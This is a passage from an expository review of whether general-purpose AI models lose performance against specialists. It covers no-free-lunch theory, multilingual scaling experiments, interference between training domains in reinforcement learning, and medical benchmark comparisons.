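Wolpert doesn't use the theorems to argue that general intelligence is impossible. He describes the even weighting as a tool for proving things about uneven ones, and writes that nobody should read the theorems as a recommendation to use that weighting. In the 1996 paper, he had already denied claiming that all algorithms are equivalent in the real world.

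For him the central result is a formula for how well a search method will do. It multiplies the probability of meeting each possible problem by how well the method does on that problem, then adds up the results. Performance therefore depends on how well the method matches the problems it is likely to meet. Researchers have spent thousands of person-years on the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities, and he says their algorithms are presumably now well matched to the versions that interest them. The formula applies to both broad and narrow methods. A method that does fairly well on a wide range of common problems can get a higher total than one that does extremely well on a few rare ones.

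Wolpert is troubled that people rely on unstated assumptions. Scientists argue about whether to favour smooth curves or short programs, but they take for granted that a theory should be judged by how well it predicts new data. That practice also needs an assumption about the world, which Wolpert says is very hard to write down mathematically. He also allows that equal averages can hide differences between methods. Method A might do much better than method B on some problems and slightly worse on a larger number. Their averages would be equal, but a cautious user could still have a reason to choose A. Wolpert speculates that such differences might one day justify cross-validation.

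### Limited resources are a separate argument

None of these theorems measures the resources needed to run a large model or divide it among many tasks. Wolpert and Macready counted only how many different candidates a method tries. They excluded measures such as clock time and ignored the type of computer, so a pocket calculator and a supercomputer that try the same candidates in the same order score the same. The only resource the theorems limit is data, since the learner sees only some of the cases, and that limit affects specialists and generalists alike.

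Arguments from limited resources also don't need the even weighting, so they can be correct in a world full of patterns, where the no-free-lunch theorems don't apply. Averaging a million predictors loses at most 20 bits of accuracy but takes about a million times as much computing as running one. Goldblum and colleagues note that a standard transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, spends a limited amount of computing on each input. It therefore can't carry out many simple procedures that would generalise well, even though the patterns involved are easy to describe. They suggest letting models compute for longer on harder inputs, which would help with this limit but wouldn't affect the theorems.

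People who work on the theory treat no-free-lunch results separately from limits on computing. Wolpert and Macready left combining the two to future work. Ebtekar and colleagues say that the trade-off between computing time and efficient use of data is beyond the scope of their paper. Majumdar proves that a system with finite resources can't transfer what it has learned to an unlimited range of tasks, but this requires a separate theorem with an explicit limit on resources. The result still allows a great deal of transfer between tasks that share structure.

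## Experiments on capacity: the cost of covering more in one model

If the capacity argument is right, a model of fixed size should get worse at its old tasks as it takes on new ones. Languages are good tasks for testing this because researchers can add Swahili to a model's training text or leave it out, and can measure its Swahili separately from its French. They can also compare the model with a specialist trained on only one language. The usual measure is loss, an average penalty that is lower when the model gives higher probabilities to the tokens (words or pieces of words) that appear in text it hasn't seen.

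*Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* (Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues, 2025) traces the best-known finding to Alexis Conneau and colleagues, who named it the "curse of multilinguality" in 2019. In a model of fixed size, adding languages improved performance at first, especially on languages with little text of their own, but past a certain point performance fell. Researchers usually explained this with the capacity argument, that languages compete for a limited number of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Much of the later evidence came from very small models. A 2024 study covered 250 languages, but its models had at most 45 million parameters.

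### What a second language costs

In *ATLAS*, Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025) ran 774 training experiments on models with 10 million to 8 billion parameters. The training text covered more than 400 languages, and the tests covered 48. About 280 of the runs used one language, 240 used two and 120 used larger mixtures. The rest continued training a multilingual model on one language.

To measure transfer, they trained a model with 2 billion parameters on d = 42 billion tokens of a target language and recorded its loss. They then trained a model of the same size on an even mix of the target and a second language, and counted the tokens, d₂, that it needed to reach the same loss. The transfer score is

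(2d − d₂)/d.

Only half of the mixed model's text is in the target language, so if the second language makes no difference, the model needs 2d tokens and the score is 0. A score of 1 would mean text in the second language helped as much as text in the target. A negative score means the second language made the target harder to learn. Longpre and colleagues measured 80 language pairs directly and estimated the rest of the 38-by-38 table from the runs that continued training an existing model.

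The average score was negative, at −0.23 for pairs that share a script and −0.39 for pairs that don't. By the formula, the mixed model needed about 12% more text in the target language than the specialist did when the scripts matched, and about 20% more when they differed. But the mixed model had also been learning another language. Two specialists would have used 84 billion tokens in total, while a mixed model with a score of −0.23 used about 94 billion and had half as many parameters as the two combined.

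Belonging to the same language family also helped, though less than sharing a script. Longpre and colleagues suggest that languages with a common script benefit from shared word fragments. Related pairs such as Spanish and Portuguese helped each other, but across all pairs, the benefit in one direction was almost uncorrelated with the benefit in the other (−0.11). English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of 30 languages, yet gained less from them than they gained from it. Some of the harm may come from interference between languages rather than from limited capacity. However, pairs that interfered in small models came closer to a score of zero in larger ones, which suggests that capacity matters.

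### A formula for adding languages

Longpre and colleagues also trained models on evenly mixed sets of 4 to 50 languages. Loss rose with the number of languages, and increasing the model's size reduced the damage more than adding text did. They fitted the results with the formula

L = L∞ + A·K^φ/N^α + B·K^ψ/D^β,

where K is the number of languages, N the number of parameters, and D the number of training tokens per language. L∞ is the loss that no model can avoid, because text is never fully predictable. The second term is the loss from having too few parameters, and the third is the loss from having too little text. A, B, α and β are positive constants. With one language, the formula reduces to the standard one for predicting a language model's loss.

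The exponents on K measure the effect of adding languages. The fitted φ is 0.11, so the loss from limited size grows slowly with the number of languages. It is about 16% higher with four languages than with one (4^0.11 ≈ 1.16), and about 54% higher with fifty. The fitted ψ is −0.04, so the loss from limited text shrinks as languages are added, by about 5% with four languages and 14% with fifty. Adding languages therefore leaves fewer parameters for each one but lets the model make better use of its text. The transfer scores combine both effects, since the mixed model had no extra parameters to make up for the second language. Most pairs can therefore have negative scores even though ψ indicates positive transfer.

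Suppose a developer wants to cover four times as many languages without raising the loss on any of them. By the formula, the way that uses the least compute is to multiply the parameters by 4^(φ/α), or about 1.4, and the text per language by 4^(ψ/β), or about 0.68. The total text then grows by a factor of 4 × 0.68, or about 2.7. Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so it grows by a factor of 1.4 × 2.7, or about 3.8.

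By the formula, a model for fifty languages needs only about 2.6 times as many parameters as a model for one. Under the even division of a budget that Goldfeder and colleagues described, it would need fifty times as many. The capacity argument is right that a model of fixed size loses something when it covers more languages, but here a relatively small increase in size makes up the loss.

The difference in training compute is also small. Four separate models would take 4 units of compute to train, about 4% more than the 3.8 for the combined model. That difference is too small to rely on, because if φ were 0.13 instead of 0.11, the combined model would take about 4.1 units, slightly more than the specialists. The difference in text is much bigger. The four specialists need 46% more in total, which matters for languages that don't have much text.

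This comparison leaves out the computation and memory needed to run the models. The combined model has 1.4 times as many parameters as one specialist, so it needs about 40% more computation per token, but four specialists take up nearly three times as much memory as the combined model. Specialists might suit a busy service with many requests in every language, while a single model would probably save money for a service with occasional requests in each. The comparison also ignores translation and documents that mix languages, which a set of one-language models can't handle well. It also assumes that every language gets an equal share of the training text, which is rarely true of real collections.

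### Starting from a generalist or from scratch

Someone who wants a model for only one language can still start with a multilingual one. Longpre and colleagues took a 2-billion-parameter model that had been trained on 420 languages, for a trillion tokens according to the paper's appendix, and continued its training on one language. They compared it with a model of the same size trained from scratch on only that language. The adapted model was better at first, but the one trained from scratch overtook it after 144 to 283 billion tokens, depending on which of eight languages they used. They do not explain why this happens.

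This supports specialists, since given enough text, earlier training on other languages became a handicap. But it is limited evidence against generalists, because the experiment compares two ways of making a specialist. The comparison also leaves out the training on the original trillion tokens, which is reasonable only for a developer who can download a model that somebody else has trained.

For many languages, 144 billion tokens is also a very large amount of text. The collection that Longpre and colleagues used has about 7.9 billion tokens of Hindi and 770 million of Swahili. A Swahili model would have to be trained on all the Swahili text about 190 times to reach the bottom of the range, with less benefit from each repeat. Developers with smaller training budgets get better results by adapting the generalist model.

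### Is the problem capacity or bad data?

Several researchers think the curse of multilinguality has less to do with the number of languages than with the quality of their text. Foroutan and colleagues trained models with 3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each. They always used 40 billion tokens for English and spread the rest over 25 to 400 other languages. When each language appeared in proportion to the text available, the English loss was 2.678 with both 25 and 400 other languages. When they gave rarer languages more than their natural share, the English loss rose from 2.675 to 2.707, or about 1%.

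The other languages followed the same pattern. Their loss stayed stable with natural proportions and rose by up to about 0.1 with boosted proportions. Part of that rise occurred because the total amount of text was fixed, which left less for the existing languages. The rise was smaller when Foroutan and colleagues held the text for those languages constant. They attribute the remainder partly to noisy text from very rare languages, calling this a "curse of data quality". They also accept that any model has a finite capacity to absorb text, in one language or many.

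Training on languages in their natural proportions is a mild test of capacity. The 400th most common language has very little text online, so the model barely has to learn it, and adding it hardly hurts performance. *ATLAS*, by contrast, gave every language an equal share of the training data, and the drop in performance was easy to see.

*Insights from Multilingual Curation for a 20-Trillion-Token Dataset* (DatologyAI, 2026) makes the stronger claim that many reported losses come from correctable faults in the data rather than from basic limits on capacity. DatologyAI prepares training data for a living, so it has an interest in this conclusion. Its researchers trained 3-billion-parameter models on 60 billion tokens, half in English and half in one of 13 other languages. Improving only the English text raised scores in 12 of the 13 other languages, by 3.9% on average. Improving only the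 other language's text raised English scores in 12 of the 13 pairings, by 1.2% on average. Improving both raised scores in the other languages by 16.9% compared with improving neither.

These are useful gains, but every model in the experiment learned only two languages, so it can't show how much performance a model would lose by learning a third or a thirteenth. Better text would presumably help a one-language model too. In a more relevant comparison, DatologyAI trained models with 3 and 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens, less than 8% of them in the 13 languages. These models matched or beat some specialised models in the languages they focus on, including Sarvam-1 (Indian languages) and Tri-7B (Korean, Japanese and Chinese), even though the specialised models used as much training compute or more. So a generalist with good data can match a specialist with worse data, but the comparison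 didn't include a specialist trained on data prepared with the same care.

Other experiments suggest that data doesn't explain the whole decline. *The Curse of Multilinguality in Lexical Normalization* (2026) tested models on rewriting informal spellings in standard form. With twelve languages, performance fell by about 40% when each new language added data, and by about 52% when the total amount of data stayed fixed. The best number of languages averaged only 2.5 in the first case and 2.1 in the second. More data didn't reverse the decline, but the experiment couldn't separate the effects of too few parameters from those of interference between languages.

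Larger models do seem to reverse the loss from adding languages. *Scaling Multilingual Pretraining of Pixel Language Models* (2026) describes models that read text as an image instead of as tokens. Going beyond four languages lowered scores for the original four on all five benchmarks, even though each language kept the same amount of text. A larger model trained on the full set of languages then beat the smaller four-language model on all five. This shows that a larger model can make up for the loss, but a larger four-language model might have done better still. New languages in a familiar script lowered scores about as much as languages in new scripts. That fits the explanation Longpre and colleagues gave for the effect of script, since a model that reads images has no word fragments to share between languages.

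Dag, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts*, provide the best evidence that parameters themselves are in short supply. They trained networks on 12 and then on 200 languages, with the amount of text per language held constant, and compared the loss on the same 12. Some networks were ordinary and others were mixtures of experts, which can have many more parameters without using more of them on each token. With 32 experts, the extra languages increased the loss by 83% less than in the ordinary networks. Poor text can't easily explain the difference, because both kinds of network were trained on the same text. Separate experts may also reduce interference between languages, which could account for some of the improvement.

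In a representative case, Dag and colleagues found that restoring the average loss after adding languages still left the model worse at many of the original languages. A developer could therefore conclude from the average that a broader model is as good as the old one, while speakers of some languages get a worse product.

### Models with enough room

Two theorems from 2026 concern what a generalist could do if capacity were its only problem. In *There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure*, Bafna, Verma and colleagues (2026) study embeddings, the lists of numbers a model uses to represent meanings. They ask how long these lists must be to represent L languages perfectly. By their definition, a perfect representation preserves the same pattern of similarities between concepts in each language, places each word closer to its translations than to any word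 for something else, and gives no two words exactly the same list.

A model can cover many languages by giving each concept a set of coordinates that every language shares and adding a few coordinates that identify the language. The number of clearly separate labels that fit into these extra coordinates grows exponentially with the number of coordinates, so the number needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of languages. Thirty extra coordinates are enough for 7,000 languages, and the 2-billion-parameter models in *ATLAS* use more than 2,000 coordinates in total.

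This removes only one possible reason for the curse. The theorem is about the number of coordinates, but a model also needs parameters to store which Swahili word belongs with which concept. The proof also depends on all languages sharing a single map of concepts, so tasks with less in common might need more coordinates.

Dalla Riva (2026), in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, proves a more general result. Suppose that the next token depends on the situation a text describes, and that a model keeps some internal record of the situation. If the model makes the best possible predictions from its record, its loss is

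H(Y | C, W) + I(Y; W | C, X),

where Y is the next token, C is the text so far, W is the situation and X is the record. The first term is the uncertainty that remains even for a predictor who knows the situation. The second, called the excess, is the information about the next token that the record has lost.

Suppose the earlier text doesn't distinguish two equally common situations, and the next word is always "yes" in one and always "no" in the other. A model whose record treats them as the same can do no better than give each word a 50% chance, so its loss is one bit per prediction, compared with zero for a model that keeps them separate. In general, the excess loss is zero exactly when the model merges only situations whose differences don't matter to its predictions.

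If a generalist trained on an even mixture of tasks has zero excess on the mixture, it has kept every distinction that matters to any of the tasks, so its excess on each task is also zero. No specialist can beat it on any of them. A specialist that has merged situations another task distinguishes does strictly worse than the generalist on that other task.

Dalla Riva also proves the reverse, that some loss is unavoidable if no setting of a model's parameters can keep all the necessary distinctions. Together, these results mean that being general doesn't cause a loss by itself, and that the capacity argument depends only on whether a particular model is big enough for a particular set of tasks.

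The theorem makes the strong assumption that a model uses its record perfectly, and it doesn't establish that ordinary training would ever find the ideal model. Dalla Riva tested the theory only on tiny models, using texts such as *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* in several languages. The theorem also leaves out the main advantage a generalist might have, which is that it can draw on what it learned elsewhere when a specialist would run short of data. In the theorem a generalist can at best tie with a specialist, because an ideal specialist is already perfect at its own task.

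If a model has to limit its complexity, the first distinctions worth dropping are those that improve predictions least for the complexity they add. Taking on too many tasks may therefore harm performance on rare or subtle cases well before the damage is visible in an average score.

### Images and frontier models

Languages are a favourable case for generalists, since people use all of them to describe the same world. Text and images differ much more, so results for languages may not carry over to models that handle both. Researchers have begun to fit similar formulas to such mixtures. Longpre and colleagues cite work by Aghajanyan and colleagues from 2023 on models that combine two kinds of data, and by Shukor and colleagues from 2025 on mixtures of fewer than ten sources, including images. Foroutan and colleagues report that Chuang and colleagues found in 2025 that the curse of multilinguality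 broke down in larger models that represent images and text together. That result is encouraging for generalists, but it concerns adding languages to a model that already handles images, and doesn't measure how much training on images worsens performance on text.

Frontier models are also far larger than any in these experiments. The direction of the results probably still applies to them, because studies with quite different designs found that larger models lose less when they take on more languages. If the formula from *ATLAS* still holds, the loss from limited size would be just over a third as large in a model with ten times as many parameters. Adding fifty languages would increase that loss by the same 54%, which would be a smaller increase in absolute terms.

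The exact figures are less trustworthy. Dag and colleagues fitted several formulas to models that used up to 590 million parameters per token, then tried to predict the results of one that used 1.15 billion. The typical error of a formula based on *ATLAS* rose from 0.10 to 0.23. The error of their own formula was smaller but still rose from 0.03 to 0.17. They traced the largest errors to languages with limited text that the model had been trained on many times. Since doubling the size made the predictions this much worse, the exponents are unlikely to hold exactly for a model hundreds of times larger.

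Larger models also need more training before a specialist trained from scratch overtakes an adapted generalist. According to Longpre and colleagues, the compute needed grows as N^1.65, where N is the number of parameters, so the amount of text grows as about N^0.65. A model with 20 billion parameters, ten times the size of theirs, would need roughly 640 billion to 1.3 trillion tokens. This is beyond the sizes they tested, but if the trend holds, only English and perhaps Russian, of the six languages whose text they counted, have enough text for a specialist that size to overtake the generalist without reading anything twice.

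## Experiments on conflict between tasks

Tasks could interfere with each other even in a model with enough capacity for all of them. Most of the recent tests of this argument compare one model trained on several skills with a specialist model for each skill.

### How two tasks conflict

Training changes a model's weights in small steps. The gradient gives, for each weight, how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. Each step moves the weights against the gradient to reduce the loss. When a model trains on two tasks at once, the standard method adds the two tasks' steps together.

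Suppose a model has only two weights. The step that reduces task A's loss fastest is (3, 1), or three units up on the first weight and one on the second. The step for task B is (−1, 1), so the combined step is their sum, (2, 2). We can measure how much a small step helps a task by multiplying it by the task's own step, weight by weight, and adding the results. Task A's own step gives A a gain of 3×3 + 1×1 = 10, and the combined step gives it 2×3 + 2×1 = 8. Task B's own step gives B a gain of 2, but the combined step gives it 2×(−1) + 2×1 = 0, because A's larger step pushes the first weight the wrong way for B.

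The usual measure of conflict is the cosine of the angle between the two steps,

cos(a, b) = (a · b)/(|a| |b|),

where a · b is the same multiply-and-add calculation and |a| is the length of a. The cosine is 1 if the steps point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite directions. At 0, a small step for one task has almost no effect on the other. In the example it is −2/√20, or about −0.45.

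In 2020 Tianhe Yu and colleagues proposed a remedy called gradient surgery. When the cosine between two tasks' steps is negative, the method removes the part of each step that opposes the other. If A's step is (3, 1) and B's is (−1, 1), they become (2, 2) and (−0.4, 1.2), which sum to (1.6, 3.2). Task A still gains 8, while B's gain rises from 0 to 1.6. In the same year Trevor Standley and colleagues tried sorting tasks into groups that help each other and giving each group its own network. Both teams assumed that plain joint training was wasteful. But in 2022 Vitaly Kurin and colleagues found that adding up the losses, with the usual precautions against overfitting, worked as well as the more elaborate methods or better.

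### One model and five domains

The question of whether tasks conflict has come up again with reinforcement learning, which developers now use to improve language models after their initial training. The model writes several answers to each prompt, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely.

*To Mix or To Merge* (2026) compares joint and separate training across five domains: maths, coding, science, following detailed instructions, and agent work (using software tools over several turns). The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with 4 billion parameters, on 14 million examples. They then trained five specialists from it for 400 steps each, and one joint model for 1,000 steps on a mixture of all five domains. Every reward came from an automatic check, such as running the model's code or comparing its answer with the correct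 one. They also merged the five specialists into a single model.

| Test | Before reinforcement learning | Specialist in that domain | Joint model | Merged specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (maths) | 56.0 | 77.7 | 81.2 | 80.6 |
| AIME 2025 (maths) | 51.3 | 70.4 | 73.4 | 74.5 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 (coding) | 55.9 | 65.0 | 63.2 | 63.3 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (coding) | 52.0 | 58.9 | 56.6 | 58.9 |
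| Humanity's Last Exam (science) | 5.8 | 6.3 | 7.2 | 7.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 42.7 | 53.8 | 53.6 | 55.2 |
| IFEval (instructions) | 79.5 | 90.9 | 93.5 | 93.9 |
| IFBench (instructions) | 38.4 | 59.5 | 61.2 | 59.2 |
| BFCL v3 (agent work) | 50.1 | 59.1 | 60.7 | 61.4 |

The joint model beat the relevant specialist on six of the nine tests. It lost by about two points on both coding tests and was almost level on GPQA Diamond, where the maths specialist scored highest, at 58.5. Training in one domain often helped in others. Training on coding alone raised the AIME 2024 score by almost 6 points, and training on instruction following alone raised it by almost 12. None of the other four specialists improved much at agent work, yet the joint model did better at it than the agent specialist.

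The joint model had more training in total than any single specialist. Its 1,000 steps took about 10,050 hours of processor time, compared with 4,780 for the maths specialist. However, maths made up only a quarter of the mixture, so the joint model had roughly 250 steps' worth of maths practice, while the specialist had 400. The joint model still did better at maths, which is good evidence that training on the other domains didn't interfere with maths. It had only about 220 steps' worth of coding practice, so its lower coding scores may be due more to a lack of practice than to interference from the other domains.

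*To Mix or To Merge* also compares merging with joint training at an equal total number of steps. A merge of five specialists, each trained for 200 steps, averaged 57.0 across the nine tests, while the joint model averaged 61.2. This is the right comparison for a developer who wants one model for everything, but it doesn't show whether a maths specialist trained for all 1,000 steps would have scored above 81.2.

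The averages also hide some losses. On AIME 2025, the joint model did better than the maths specialist on 12 problems, worse on 9 and the same on 9. Its success rate rose from 5% to 55% on one problem and fell from 81% to 58% on another.

The joint model showed a larger loss in a skill that nobody had trained, judging whether its own reasoning was good enough to support a correct answer. The average score was 83.3 before reinforcement learning and at least 77 for every specialist, but 58.1 for the joint model. Part of this drop may be a formatting problem, since the scoring counted any unreadable verdict as negative. The rest of the drop is a sign of interference that the nine main tests did not detect.

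### Merging specialists

Merging separately trained specialists into one model provides another test, because the specialists can't interfere with each other during training. If joint training did serious damage, the merged model should do much better than the jointly trained one.

Averaging the specialists' weights, the simplest method, gave a mean score of only 53.7. A method that drops small weight changes and resolves disagreements about direction reached 61.0. Distillation did best, at 61.6. In this approach, which some laboratories use for models they release, a single student model writes answers and learns from the predictions of the specialist in each domain. Distillation beat joint training by only 0.4 points and took about 70% more processor time, including the time to train the specialists. Merging can itself lower scores, but these results show little sign that training on the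 five domains together lowers them much.

### When training does harm

Cai, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery*, got much worse results when they combined maths with open-ended chat. They rewarded correct maths answers, but scored chat replies with a reward model, which estimates how much people would like a reply, because no program can check whether one is good. When they trained Qwen-2.5-7B on maths and then chat, its chat score was 9.6 points below that of a model trained only on chat. When they trained it on chat and then maths, its maths score was 1.3 points below that of a model trained only on maths.

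Both figures are for the domain trained second, so they measure how much the first round of training reduced the effectiveness of the second, not forgetting. Cai and colleagues suggest that maths training made the model's answers less varied, which left fewer alternatives to choose from during chat training. Chat training increased variety, so it did less harm to the maths training that followed.

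The model's chat score also dropped sharply when maths training came after chat training. This forgetting was more extreme in Llama-3.1-8B, which scored −0.1 on chat after training on chat and then maths, compared with 31.0 in the reverse order. Mixing the two domains from the start didn't solve the problem. Even with a mixture of 90% maths, Qwen did worse at maths than the model trained only on maths.

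Sequential training can also reduce performance when every answer is checkable. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base on maths, science and logic puzzles in all six possible orders, as well as on a mixture of the three. Specialist models, each trained on a single domain, averaged 69.7 in their own domains. The best order, logic then maths then science, averaged 70.0, but science then maths then logic averaged only 56.3. Although that model trained on logic last, it scored 63.8 on logic, compared with 88.1 for the logic specialist.

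The mixture had the highest average, 71.9. It scored higher than the specialists on logic (95.4 against 88.1) and science (40.0 against 38.3) but lower on maths (80.4 against 82.8). Training on the same three domains could therefore produce a model much worse than the specialists or slightly better on average, depending on how the researchers arranged the training.

### Damage without visible conflict

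If opposing gradients cause interference, the cosine should give some warning of it. Two studies from 2026 found that it often doesn't.

In *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair*, Ding, Xiong and Yang (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on coding, maths, question answering and creative writing, in that order. Its maths score fell from 66.5 after the maths stage to 59.9 after question answering and 57.7 after creative writing. Yet when they trained a model on all four domains together, the cosine between its maths and question-answering gradients stayed close to zero.

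A single cosine for the whole model can hide conflicts in some parts that are offset by agreement in others. Ding and colleagues found both conflict and agreement between the two domains' steps, depending on the part of the network. They also found that training on different domains made the largest changes to mostly different neurons, the small units that make up each layer. But the model used many of the same neurons for maths and question answering when it produced answers. Training on question answering can therefore make the model worse at maths by changing neurons it uses for maths, even if maths training hardly changed them.

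There is also a mathematical reason why the cosine can fail. Let g be the gradient of the maths loss at the end of maths training, and δ the change in the weights during later training. The maths loss then changes by

g · δ + ½ κ |δ|²,

where κ is the average curvature, a measure of how sharply the loss bends upwards in the direction of δ. When maths training has nearly finished, g is close to zero, and so is the first term, whichever way δ points. The damage then comes mostly from the second.

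For example, suppose the maths loss is 50x² + 0.5y² above its minimum, and training has brought both weights, x and y, to zero. The gradient is zero, so there is no conflict to detect. If later training moves y by 0.1, the loss rises by 0.005, but if it moves x by 0.1, the loss rises by 0.5, a hundred times as much.

Ding and colleagues tested this explanation by choosing changes that seemed likely to have damaged maths and measuring the curvature along them. At the end of maths training, the curvature was 4.5 to 7.4 times as high as in comparable random directions. It became negative at some later points, so the picture of a steep-sided valley doesn't describe the whole process. They got more direct evidence by undoing the later training in a selected 9.8% of the network. The model regained 57% of the maths accuracy it had lost through training on question answering, and its question-answering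 score barely changed.

In *One Step, One Lead*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran 32 trials in which they gave a model one step of maths training followed by one step of chat training. They measured the damage from the chat step as the increase in loss on other maths problems. Some of the worst damage occurred when the two gradients were aligned. A measure of conflict based on the cosine between the gradients had a correlation of −0.19 with the damage, so it was not a useful warning sign.

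One reason is that the cosine compares both gradients at the same point, but the second step begins only after the first has moved the weights. Lin and colleagues therefore measured how far the chat step reversed the maths step's effects on individual token probabilities. This reversal had a modest correlation of 0.40 with the damage, but the estimate is uncertain (95% interval 0.05 to 0.69), and the experiment changed only 2.5% of the model's parameters.

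### Why the results differ

The largest difference is between joint and sequential training. In joint training, every domain keeps influencing the weights, so training can correct damage soon after it occurs, whereas nothing protects the earlier skills in sequential training. Ding and colleagues' model scored 57.7 in maths after sequential training on four domains and 64.8 after joint training on the same four, compared with 66.8 for the maths specialist.

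But sequential training doesn't always cause much forgetting. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes models trained on one domain at a time, and argues that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than training on fixed examples. The researchers expected problems when two domains reward opposite behaviour on similar questions, such as short answers in one and detailed working in the other, so they removed maths and competitive programming questions from the stage that trained the model on human preferences. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) adds that the best order of domains depends on the model.

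*Simple Recipe Works* (2026) reports little forgetting in robot-control models that learned tasks one after another. The training combined a large pretrained model, reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts, and a method that restricts how much the weights can change. Removing any one of the three brought the forgetting back.

The type of reward helps to explain why joint training worked in *To Mix or To Merge* but not in Cai and colleagues' experiments. *To Mix or To Merge* used only checkable rewards, while Cai and colleagues combined rewards for correct maths answers with a reward model's scores for chat. But open-ended rewards can't be the whole explanation. When Ding and colleagues trained on tasks in sequence, question answering lowered the maths score by 6.6 points, and creative writing, which another AI model graded, lowered it by only a further 2.2.

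Related domains seem to affect each other more strongly, but their similarity doesn't indicate whether the effect will be helpful or harmful. The maths score of Ding and colleagues' coding specialist rose from 43.2 to 59.6 after its training. Question answering, whose active neurons overlapped most with those for maths, harmed maths performance the most. Creative writing shared the fewest neurons with the other domains.

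### Do the repairs work?

Cai and colleagues' remedy, Modular Gradient Surgery, applies the 2020 method separately to each component of the network, so it can deal with a conflict in one component without altering the others. With Qwen, the average score across all their tests was 40.4 for plain joint training, 44.2 for surgery on the whole network, and 44.9 for the modular version. The modular version therefore added little here, though it helped more when they trained Llama on three domains.

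The reported gaps imply that the chat-only model scored 47.9 in chat and the maths-only model scored 61.7 in maths. Joint training with modular surgery scored 50.6 in chat, 2.7 points above the chat-only model, and 60.0 in maths, 1.7 points below the maths-only model.

Lin and colleagues then tested the method on four domains. On a model with 30 billion parameters, it raised the average from 43.0 to 45.6. On one with 8 billion, it lowered the average from 35.1 to 32.7, and the coding score fell from 21.2 to 8.8. Their own method, which gives one domain the lead at each step and discourages reversals of the previous step, averaged 48.2 on the larger model and 37.4 on the smaller one. But a simple penalty for moving too far from the starting point reached 37.0 on the smaller model. They didn't compare these methods with a full set of specialists, so the scores don't show how much of the gap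 remains.

Of the repairs that worked, a short period of extra training required the fewest resources. After their four-stage sequence, Ding and colleagues briefly trained the model on maths again. Its maths score rose from 57.7 to 66.0, and its score in every other domain fell by no more than 0.6 points. The repaired model still scored slightly below the specialist in each domain, by 1.6 points in coding and by less than a point in the other three. They ran each experiment only once, so differences this small could be due to chance.

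### Interference inside a single subject

Specialists can suffer from interference too. Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, trained language models only on maths problems. The models became more accurate on average, but after about 300 steps they could solve fewer problems within 256 attempts than before training. Problems that the models could already solve fairly often dominated the training, and getting better at these made correct answers to harder problems less likely.

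Nguyen and colleagues reduced this damage by training only on problems that the model rarely solved, while discouraging it from losing solutions it already had. A developer who builds a maths specialist to avoid interference from chat or coding would still face interference between maths problems.

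## Comparisons that general models win

In most of the training experiments, one team built both the generalist and the specialists from the same starting model. Comparisons between finished products are messier, but they are a more direct test of the claim that specialists have an advantage, because that claim is about the best systems of each kind. In medicine, laboratory science, image analysis, mathematics and programming, general-purpose models have beaten systems built or adapted for the job.

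### What a fair comparison needs

A fair test of whether specialising helps would compare two systems that differ only in how many other tasks they have learned. Both would have the same data about the task, the same amount of computing, the same release date and the same tools. If a medical tool from 2024 loses to a chatbot from 2026, it may have lost because it was specialised, but also because it was older and smaller, or because only the chatbot could search the web.

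Few published comparisons control for even two of these differences. In *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support*, most medical models did no better than several general ones. The paper warns against concluding that medical training doesn't work, because the models also differed in age, design and scale of training.

A general model that beats a specialist can refute the claim that specialists have an advantage, even if the general model cost a hundred times as much to train. Equal conditions matter for explaining the result and for predicting whether a better-funded specialist would have won.

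### The *Nature Medicine* study

The most disputed comparison involves OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, two tools that answer doctors' questions. *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) reported that three general models beat both. *Nature Medicine* published an expanded version in June 2026, with newer models and a new test in which doctors rated the answers.

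TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments* describes the three stages of the comparison. The first used 500 MedQA questions, which are in the style of the American medical licensing exam. The second used 500 items from HealthBench, which scores answers by how well they agree with expert clinicians. The third used 100 real questions that clinicians typed into a private version of GPT at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system. Twelve clinicians rated the answers to these 100 questions from 1 to 4 without knowing which system wrote them.

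| System | MedQA (% correct) | HealthBench (out of 100) | Real questions (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4 | 79.3 | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2 | 88.0 | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2 | 77.0 | 3.52 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6 | 62.6 | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4 | 61.3 | 3.17 |
| Google's AI Overview | not tested | not tested | 3.27 |

The general models took the top three places at every stage, but some of the gaps were small. Claude beat OpenEvidence on MedQA by three questions out of 500. According to the journal's *Peer Review File*, all twelve clinicians ranked the general models above the clinical tools overall. They agreed much less about individual answers, though their scores for the same answer were usually within a point of each other.

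The systems didn't differ detectably in how often they gave harmful advice or made things up. UpToDate refused to answer 19% of the questions. OpenEvidence got its lowest marks for clarity (2.84), and Vishwanath and colleagues concluded that its weakness was communication rather than knowledge. Some of the general models' lead may therefore come from clearer writing.

One of the reviewers pointed out that both clinical tools are built on language models. Their makers adapt a model by training it further on medicine, or by having it look up documents before it answers, but they don't publish which model they start from. The study therefore compared the newest general models with adapted versions of unknown ones. Adaptation may have improved the underlying models a great deal without making them as good as the newest general models.

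### Objections to the study

The reviewers' main worry was contamination. MedQA and HealthBench are public, so the general models may have seen the questions during training. OpenAI also created HealthBench, and in the first version of the study an OpenAI model graded the answers. Vishwanath and colleagues replaced that grader with a panel of the same three general models they were testing. One reviewer said that letting the models grade themselves was still a problem, so the clinicians' ratings should be the primary evidence. Those ratings also avoided the contamination problem because they were based on real questions that had never been public.

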